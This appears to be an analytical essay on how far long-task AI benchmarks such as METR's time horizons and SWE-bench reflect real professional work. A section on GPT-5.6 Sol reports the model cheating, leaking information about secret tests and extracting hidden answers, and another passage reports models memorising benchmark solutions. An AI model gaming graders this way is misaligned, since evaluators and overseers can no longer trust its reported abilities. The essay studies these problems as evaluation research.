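METR's original results are a rough test of the argument, because the suite included single steps that take a person only seconds. The table gives average success rates on these steps and on the two groups of longer tasks.

| Model | Single steps | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
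| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

GPT-4 Turbo completed all 66 short steps but fewer than a quarter of the HCAST tasks. The steps are a small sample of what software developers do, and many are multiple-choice questions, so these results don't establish that the model could do every short task. Still, its success on short steps did not carry over to longer work. Missing outside context can explain little of the difference, because METR designed the longer tasks to need very little of it. Most of the difficulty must have come from the longer tasks themselves, including the links between their steps.

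### Maintainers and contractors on the same repairs

Kwa and colleagues used five real issues (written bug reports or requests for changes) from one of METR's internal code repositories to test the effect of context. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve each issue, then gave some of the issues to outside contractors like those it uses to time its test tasks. It also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues.

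Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's proposed change. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it into the project as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so METR split it. The table shows the four jobs that a contractor attempted, with the extra time calculated by subtraction.

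| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Extra time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 | 0.88 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 | 0.02 |

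Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should have completed most five-minute tasks, but it scored zero on the comments. The results were reasonably consistent with the contractors' times, since a model with a 39-minute horizon will often fail at a 90-minute task. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the work of people with little context.

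The evidence is limited to four jobs and three models from 2024. The contractors and the models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often did not know the project's tools, and one had to ask what DVC (a program for tracking data files) was. The models knew the tools but seemed to have trouble with the wider codebase. The time contractors take may therefore stop predicting model performance as models get better at handling either the tools or the codebase but not both.

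Context also helps people judge work. Different maintainers' scores for the same solutions correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors.

### The meaning of "an eight-hour task"

METR times skilled people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task is not equivalent to a day's work for someone who has worked on the project for years.

Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on all four internal issues in the table, even though one issue took the maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know an unfamiliar project than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. If so, a job that takes an insider eight hours would take a contractor about nine to nine and a half. If contractors instead always took 5 to 18 times as long, the same job would be a 40-to-144-hour task on METR's scale.

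METR's check of another benchmark supports the idea that learning unfamiliar code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source software, and its annotators estimated how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took between 8 and 84 minutes on four issues that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes. On two issues rated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours, as estimated.

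These samples are too small to settle the question. Longer jobs may also require more context, such as past decisions and the wishes of several coworkers. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often need weeks before they contribute economic value. The longest of the internal jobs took a maintainer almost four hours, but no contractor attempted it. Both conversions remain possible, so the 5-to-18-fold ratio may not hold for work that takes an insider a full day.

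The problem is smaller, but still present, in METR's usual test tasks, which need little context. METR reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts and found that contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR therefore thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their normal job. But Kwa and colleagues also mention that METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times.

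### METR's trials with developers on their own projects

METR has also studied people working on projects they already know. In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

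METR had recently reported that AI agents could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, and METR (2025) worried that readers would take the trial as evidence that AI tools were not useful in general. The two results are compatible, because the trial compared developers working with and without AI tools on projects that the developers knew well and the tools did not. But the trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from this missing context, since it measured people working with AI, while the earlier result measured AI working alone.

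The result is dated because the tools have changed a lot since early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

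METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

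METR said it was redesigning the study and listed several options. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit people who depend on AI. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing only certain tasks, and METR has since used this design in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. But a fixed task from outside the developer's own project lacks the context that made the original trial informative about bundled work.

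Surveys can cover people's normal work, but they rely on self-assessment. METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people had overestimated their gains before.

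### Human help in OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides more recent evidence from inside a company. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks from its own researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

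Fortune (2026) mistook these hours for running time when it described tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours".

OpenAI does not say how much help people gave. An intervention might be a single sentence of clarification or a long correction, and a researcher might also step in because they had changed their mind. The figure also doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help, but it does show that these success rates can't be compared directly with METR's, because an agent in METR's tests has to finish alone. A researcher at OpenAI can supply missing context whenever the agent needs it, so an agent may be useful there for an eight-hour task that it couldn't complete alone.

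People also did much of the work surrounding these tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Strong and weak bundles

Some tasks are much easier to separate from a job than others. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone while the person does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes over one of them and the person's job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, separating them costs too much, so AI improves the work but the person stays responsible for all of it.

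Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong. The first is unpredictable demand, as with the customer service calls. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm told one of his co-authors that constant switching between AI and people would cost too much. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. The third is that when several contributors produce a result together, mistakes are hard to trace to one of them, and clients and regulators want someone accountable.

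Travel agents show what can happen when part of a job is a weak bundle, meaning its tasks are easy to separate. Customers could book flights and hotels online, and employment in the occupation is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents moved towards planning and luxury travel, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6% over a decade and the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5%. Garicano attributes the difference to the accountant's stronger bundle, which includes interpreting the law for a particular client and signing the audit.

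These examples fit the theory but don't test it, since many other things affect employment. There is little research on which bundles will last, as Garicano acknowledged in a recorded talk, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). The theory still helps to interpret long-task results. METR keeps only tasks that a stranger can complete from written instructions, so its suite consists of work that is easy to separate. A long horizon on such tasks is good evidence about weak bundles but tells us much less about strong ones.

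### The cost of handing over parts of a job

Briefing an agent and checking its work can take up most of the time saved by handing off parts of a job. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and an agent can do six one-hour parts of it. The person needs 45 minutes per part to brief the agent and check the result, which adds up to 4.5 hours. They spend another two hours on the parts they keep, so the job takes them 6.5 hours. The agent has done three-quarters of the job but saved the person only 1.5 hours.

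If the agent sometimes fails and the person has to redo those parts from the beginning, the saving is

n(pL − c)

Here n is the number of parts, L is the length of each part, c is the time for briefing and checking, and p is the agent's success rate. The person saves 18 minutes over the day if the success rate is 80%, but loses 18 minutes if it is 70%. The agent must succeed more than c/L of the time, which is 75% in this example, to save any time.

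In METR's experiment with internal issues, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, while three of the four jobs in the table took them only five minutes to do themselves. On jobs that small, checking alone could use up most of the time an AI saves, although the easier issues were also quicker to check.

The example assumes that the person checks every part separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, lets the agent carry its results from one step to the next, so that a person checks only the end of the chain. If all six parts were consecutive and took 90 minutes in total to brief and check, the saving would rise to 4.5 hours. However, the person's own two hours of work may fall between the agent's parts, and each interruption requires another handover. In a longer chain, an early mistake may also go unnoticed until the end.

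### Whether agents can acquire the context

Agents with longer memories and access to a company's records might be able to learn much of the missing context. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone for their forecasts partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and generate value around then. They suggest that an AI system with a one-month horizon could acquire context as a new employee does, and then do tasks that depend on it.

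This is plausible, but the horizon alone would not show it. METR's tasks require little context, so a model could complete a month of self-contained work without showing that it can learn how an organisation works. The time people need for onboarding also varies, from a few weeks to more than a year according to a source that Kwa and colleagues cite.

Some early evidence suggests that agents can acquire and keep context. InfoQ reports that when Carlini's agents got stuck on a bug, they often kept a document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. OpenAI says its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and colleagues report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. An outside expert would not know this infrastructure, so the agents must be learning about it from some source. But the evidence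 is partly anecdotal, and infrastructure is a favourable case because code, logs and error messages record much of what an agent needs to know.

Better access to context could make a large difference even if agents became no more skilled. In the eight-hour example, cutting the briefing and checking time for each part from 45 minutes to 15 would triple the saving to 4.5 hours. Gans finds that AI can change which tasks belong to a job without automating any of them, just by reducing the loss of context between workers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) likewise describes how tasks can regroup into new jobs after an existing bundle breaks apart. Garicano said in his talk that unbundling is the real threat to workers, because if coordination costs fall, AI will do more of the tasks and leave only the shells of jobs.

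Records will not contain everything an agent needs to know, because many conversations leave no written trace and people may not decide what they want until they see a draft. Garicano says people also often keep what they know to themselves unless they trust the person asking. Responsibility is a different obstacle, because it isn't information that an agent could learn. A bank relies on an audit partly because the accountant who signed it bears the legal risk. Garicano thinks AI could in principle take on that responsibility, but it would need its own equivalents of professional licensing, company registers and courts that can compel testimony. Until those exist, a person will still have to check an audit closely enough to sign it, even if an agent can do all the work.

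## Clean feedback and work that no test can grade

Evaluators isolate tasks from their surroundings partly so that a program can grade them. For this they need clean feedback, meaning a quick, unambiguous and easily obtained signal of whether the work is right, such as a test that passes or fails. Much professional work has no such signal. A company that adopts a new pricing strategy may wait a year for the results, and even then may not know how much of the change in profit came from the strategy.

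### The agent's signal and the evaluator's score

Clean feedback can come as a signal to the agent while it works or as the score the evaluator needs once the agent has finished. The same program can provide both, but it doesn't have to. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent sees a software issue and the code but not the tests that will grade its solution, so the evaluator gets a clean score while the agent has to find its own way to check its progress.

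Feedback during a task can raise an agent's success rate by letting it retry. Suppose an agent finds the right answer in 30% of independent attempts. If the agent learns from a checker after each attempt whether its answer is right, its chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Without the checker, the agent may find the right answer on its third attempt and still submit a wrong one. The 83% success rate would apply only to work with a similar checker.

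Kwa and colleagues observed this problem in METR's tasks. Without unit tests or answer-checking scripts, all the models they tested often struggled to tell whether a solution was correct. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function when it had reason to probe the function sparingly.

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested agents on web design and teaching materials, with automatic checks that could return a diagnosis and the next step to take. Agents recovered from 70.3% of the errors observed, and recovery depended more on the quality of the feedback than on how often errors occurred.

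The evaluator's score can also inflate a result by covering only what a program can check. In algorithmic scoring, a program grades the work without human judgement, while in holistic scoring, people judge whether the work could be used as it is. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives documentation as an example of the difference. It is hard to write a test for the quality of an explanation, so an agent can get full marks for code that other people can't follow.

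### Gradable tasks and training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method AI companies use to train models, also relies on algorithmic scores. The model attempts many tasks, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely.

Any task that a program can grade can become a training exercise of this kind, so a long-task evaluation may resemble the model's training even if the developer has never seen the particular tasks. METR concluded from this in its January 2026 post that, to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, an evaluator would essentially have to build more realistic training exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

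This is a reason to expect better results on gradable work than on other work, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. The difference might also shrink. METR points out that language models could judge documentation or style, and that developers could train on those judgments. If the judgments are good enough, the lack of a program to grade the work would be a smaller obstacle.

### METR's messiness score

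METR tried to estimate how much such differences matter within its own suite. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder than their test tasks and to affect how well agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has. Five of the features concern feedback.

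| Feature | What it means | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| No provided verification | The agent has no ready way to check its answer during the task | The agent's signal |
| Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect | The agent's signal |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't check everything that counts | The evaluator's score |
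| Implicit generalisability | An answer can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the grading takes this into account | The evaluator's score |
| Non-explicit scoring | The instructions leave out grading information that would affect the best approach | The evaluator's score |

The other 11 include limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone, opponents that exploit weak play, and surroundings that change on their own. So a task can be quite messy and still have a clean test.

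The tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To separate messiness from length, "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" predicted agents' success rate on each HCAST task from the task's length, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the prediction. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.25).

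METR had no tasks as messy as a research paper, so there is no evidence that the trend in these results continues that far. If it did continue in a straight line, success on a research paper would be 47 to 96 points lower than on an average test task of the same length.

Performance improved similarly over time on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

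They also warn that the 16 features are somewhat biased against the models of the time, because they chose features that seemed to give those models trouble. This could exaggerate the effect of messiness, and the estimate may not hold for much later models.

The effect is hard to predict. In one experiment, METR made the task of finding a fact in a folder of documents messier by scrambling the file names and giving less information about where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", so o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was named "ARA report", and guessed. The messier version left out the phrase, and o1 searched more broadly.

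### Whether the messier half should be the headline

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin draws a much more critical conclusion from the same analysis. He considers the messier half of METR's task suite more realistic, because METR describes the messiness features as differences between its tasks and hard real-world tasks. No model succeeded on more than 30% of that half. Witkin argues that there is a strong case for making this METR's main result, and that the benchmark would have had far less influence if METR had done so.

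Witkin's 30% is a success rate at one point in time, while METR puts more weight on the trend. The two positions are compatible, because a 30% success rate could be rising as fast as the rate on cleaner tasks.

Witkin's 30% figure also reflects more than messiness. Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tend to take longer, and agents do worse on long tasks anyway. If success on messier tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 points, it must have reached at least 40%, so Witkin's figure must include longer tasks or leave out the latest models in METR's analysis. Either way, it describes models from 2025 or earlier.

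Witkin is right that a single horizon for the whole suite hides a large difference between its tasks. But the messier half would not be a good substitute for real work either, because even its messiest tasks have only half of the 16 features, and a program grades them too. METR's finding about the trend has the same limitation, since two similar trends within this narrow range don't show what happens on much messier work.

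A reader who replied to Witkin suggested that critics should predict exactly how far METR's results will generalise, so that later research could check the predictions. Two METR studies allow this kind of check for scoring, because METR graded the same software work by both tests and human review.

### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

The first study used 18 issues from METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a project with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them as an agent and graded the results with the original developers' tests, which the agent did not see. METR's own staff then reviewed one solution for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it into its main code without substantial further work.

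The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 57%. Four of the 15 reviewed solutions had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. The table gives the share of reviewed solutions with each type of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 solutions) | Passed the tests (4 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
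| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

All 15 solutions had at least three of the five problems. Apart from failures in core function, the problems were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Passing the tests was good evidence that the main logic worked but showed very little about the rest, although four solutions are too few for a firm conclusion.

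The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four passing solutions ready. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue, so about a third of the work remained. METR describes these repair times as very rough.

The large drop came from the change in grading, not from issues that were unusually difficult for the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, and a curve with METR's usual steepness predicts a success rate of about 44% on tasks of 1.3 hours, which is close to the actual 38%.

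Several features of the study make the drop larger than it would be elsewhere. Both projects are mature, have hundreds of contributors and enforce high standards, while a small private project might accept undocumented code. METR also used a basic agent set-up and gave the agent only one attempt. With 15 solutions, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

### Whether maintainers would merge it

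For the second, larger study, METR (2026) recruited four actual maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 solutions that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The models were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which solutions came from AI. For the main analysis, it counted every solution that failed the automated tests as rejected.

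Human reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the share of solutions that passed the tests. Without it, the difference was about 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing solutions, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

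Some rejected solutions were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests. The reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted more solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more failures of core function among its solutions that had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which was a particular weakness of GPT-5.

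METR also converted both kinds of grades into time horizons, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long each issue takes a person.

| Model | 50% horizon, graded by tests | 50% horizon, graded by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

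METR estimates that the overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is roughly sevenfold. The individual values are uncertain because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths, so some horizons are extrapolated beyond the data. They also can't be compared directly with METR's usual horizons, which use a different task suite and different estimates of human time.

The size of the overstatement at any one time is well supported for these projects, but the data don't show whether it is growing. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

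METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might also solve many of the quality problems. Other conditions favoured the models, because METR removed leftover debugging files from their solutions and asked maintainers to ignore missing tests.

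### Tests that reject correct solutions

Algorithmic scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

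The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of all the problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem was to change the diagrams that the code-checking tool pylint draws. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

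In another 18.8%, the tests covered work the agent had not been asked to do. One problem came from a change that had fixed three separate bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to the problems that were difficult for o3, and correspond to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so part of the slowdown may have come from the tests.

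METR's merge study found far fewer mistakes of this kind. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, which makes faulty tests more likely. A solution that fails a faulty test can also still be wrong, since the model may have misinterpreted the issue too. METR did not choose its 31 solutions at random, so its result is not a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark either.

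Some models passed the faulty tests anyway by relying on memory, which raises scores instead of lowering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original solutions or exact details of the descriptions for some problems.

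METR's suite may have a similar problem. Witkin identified 35 of its HCAST task groups and found that 11 had public solutions, while another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Success on those tasks is therefore weaker evidence of ability, although this doesn't show that any model memorised the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro. It explained that people wrote the original issues and tests for human collaboration, often with long discussions between contributors. They wrote each test to check one specific change, so it can be too strict for judging other solutions. Without the discussion, an agent may lack information about what the tests require.

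### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting the grading program. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

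METR normally counts such runs as failures. The alternatives raise the horizon, and excluding the runs also makes it far less certain.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Exclude | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | – |

The first treatment may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The last gives it credit for work it did not do. Excluding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

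The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, this one scoring decision can change the result by about a year and a half of progress.

METR judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The model's cheating rate may depend on the instructions. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result.

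This kind of cheating requires a weakness in the program or the set-up. People at METR review suspicious runs, so even its algorithmic scores depend partly on human judgement about what counts as a legitimate solution.

### Research that its judges rejected

For some work, nobody could write a sufficient test in advance. An experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer its research question. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), tested agents on such work in July 2026 with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question of a strong, still-unpublished research paper, and that paper's authors graded the agents' work.

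An agent can't have memorised an unpublished paper, and the judges know the subject far better than most outside reviewers. AI-written papers submitted to an ordinary conference would be judged by overworked reviewers whose decisions are partly random.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a large machine learning conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results.

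Both projects would have passed a test of whether the code ran. The time horizon comes largely from tasks where working code is most of the goal, so it may be a fair guide to the engineering part of research but a poor guide to the rest. These projects would probably score between 9 and 15 on METR's messiness scale, higher than every task in its original suite.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there are many kinds of research. Authors may also prefer their own approach and so undervalue a different but reasonable one. Still, Kirgis and colleagues reported a lack of substantial progress, which a mild preference of this kind would hardly explain.

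### Expert rubrics as a remedy

Having experts judge every result takes a lot of time. At half an hour per run, experts would need about 500 hours to review the roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation of a single model. A week-long project could take much longer than half an hour to assess.

A cheaper option is for experts to write a rubric describing good work, which language models then use to grade each run. LH-Bench does this for two kinds of work. In one, agents turn 33 designs from the design program Figma into working web pages. In the other, they use supplied sources to create videos, animations and presentations for 183 chapters of 41 courses.

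Gupta and Chandwani had experts describe the right workflow as events that a judge can verify from a record of the run. For example, a web designer should define shared colours and fonts before building individual components. Checking whether the agent first created the file that defines these shared styles is easier than deciding whether it "planned well". For the web pages, three language models grade the process, and another model compares screenshots of the finished pages with the original design.

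The expert rubrics made the judges more consistent. Gupta and Chandwani measured agreement with κ, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On the same 92 runs, κ was 0.46 with rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with rubrics written by experts. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement on 73% and 80% of cases. People who compared the finished products also made the same main division between stronger and weaker systems.

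Considerable disagreement remains at κ = 0.60. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, since several models can make the same mistake. Human judges disagree too. METR found that maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written solutions their own projects had merged.

Disagreement matters most when systems have similar scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 4.19 for its web pages and Codex with GPT-5.2 scored 3.94, with margins of 0.28 and 0.36. These scores are too close to rank the two with confidence. Claude Code also received the automatic diagnoses after each preview, while Codex did not, so the scores don't compare the models alone.

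Rubrics still require a lot of expert labour. For the web pages alone, four experienced front-end engineers wrote the guidance and grading criteria. Specialists in teaching design planned the course chapters and marked the source passages that supported them. A benchmark for legal or medical work would need new experts and new criteria.

A rubric for the process can also penalise an unusual method that works. An agent that defines its colours last might lose marks even if its page matches the design exactly. LH-Bench reports separate scores for the process and the product, so readers can at least see where this happens.

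LH-Bench uses expert guidance both to instruct the agent and as a basis for grading. An agent that does well has shown it can follow an expert's written workflow, which is useful but easier than working out the right workflow alone. Outside the benchmark, someone would have to write that guidance first.

OpenAI also recommends more human judgement, citing the holistic grading in GDPval. It calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Language-model judges would require fewer resources, but developers can also train models on any rubric that these judges can apply reliably. Gupta and Chandwani released their rubrics and human judgements partly for use in training, so future models may learn to satisfy the criteria that were meant to test them.

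## Test environments that stand still

Even a careful expert's grade covers only the situation in the test. Most long-task evaluations use a static environment, where only the agent's own actions change anything significantly. An agent fixing a bug there finds every file as it left it an hour earlier. In a company, a coworker might have rewritten one of the files in the meantime, or the customer might have dropped the request.

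Processes can still run in a static environment if the agent starts them. An agent that trains a small model has to wait for the training to finish, but nothing else happens while it waits.

### Four ways in which real work differs

Kwa and colleagues list static environments among the systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work, along with three related ones.

| Departure from a static environment | Example from real work | METR's original suite |
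|---|---|---|
| Facts change on their own | A supplier raises its prices after the agent has planned an order | Environments are typically static |
| Other agents respond | A competitor undercuts the agent's price | No task involves another autonomous agent |
| Resources run out | A fixed budget has to last for the whole project | None of the single-step tasks and few HCAST tasks depend on using a scarce resource well |
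| Mistakes cannot be undone | The agent pays the wrong company | Very few tasks punish a single mistake |

There are small exceptions. Five tasks require code that can withstand an adversary, and an agent can ruin an HCAST task by submitting its answer too early.

METR's messiness score includes precisely defined versions of all four. Changing facts count only if they matter to success for a significant part of the task. A scarce resource must be hard to replace, such as a limited number of guesses, and the usual limits on time and text don't count. For mistakes, the raters asked whether a performer at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their best possible score in the first half of the attempt. A task with a 5% chance of such a mistake would not count, although someone who did ten of these tasks would have a 40%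 chance of making at least one.

The four departures can reinforce each other. Kwa and colleagues expect other agents to make tasks harder because strategy, real-time coordination and predicting what others will do become more important. Opponents also make mistakes more damaging, as in chess, where a single blunder greatly reduces the chance of winning. Similarly, an agent tested on breaking into a simulated company network can set off any number of alarms and keep trying if nobody defends the network, but a real security team might lock it out after the first alarm.

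METR made its tasks forgiving partly to limit the cost of human baselines. Kwa and colleagues write that the differences from real work make it uncertain whether the rapid progress on such tests will generalise. They think accurate forecasts may require benchmarks designed to avoid these limitations. Their analysis of messiness adds all 16 features together, so it doesn't show how much these four features matter.

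### Hidden facts and changing facts

Agents can also fail because they can't see the relevant facts, even if those facts never change. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) tested how agents handle this by having them explore three partly visible environments to discover hidden rules. Runs averaged more than 60 tool calls in the standard version and more than 400 in the largest. People scored much higher than the agents.

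In a partly visible but static environment, an agent that has discovered a rule can rely on it for the rest of the run. In a changing environment, correct knowledge goes out of date, so the agent has to recheck what it has learned. A good result on hidden but fixed rules is therefore no evidence that an agent would notice a change. METR's list of messiness features has separate entries for tasks that require gathering unknown information and for environments that change. Real work often combines hidden information with change, for example when a supplier raises a price without telling anyone.

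### Why change matters more in longer work

Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts, such as prices, delivery dates and people's availability, and each has a 2% chance of changing on any given day. If the facts change independently, the chance that all of them are still true after d days is 0.98^(20d).

| Time since the plan was made | Chance that all 20 facts still hold |
|---|---|
| Half a day | 82% |
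| 1 day | 67% |
| 5 days | 13% |
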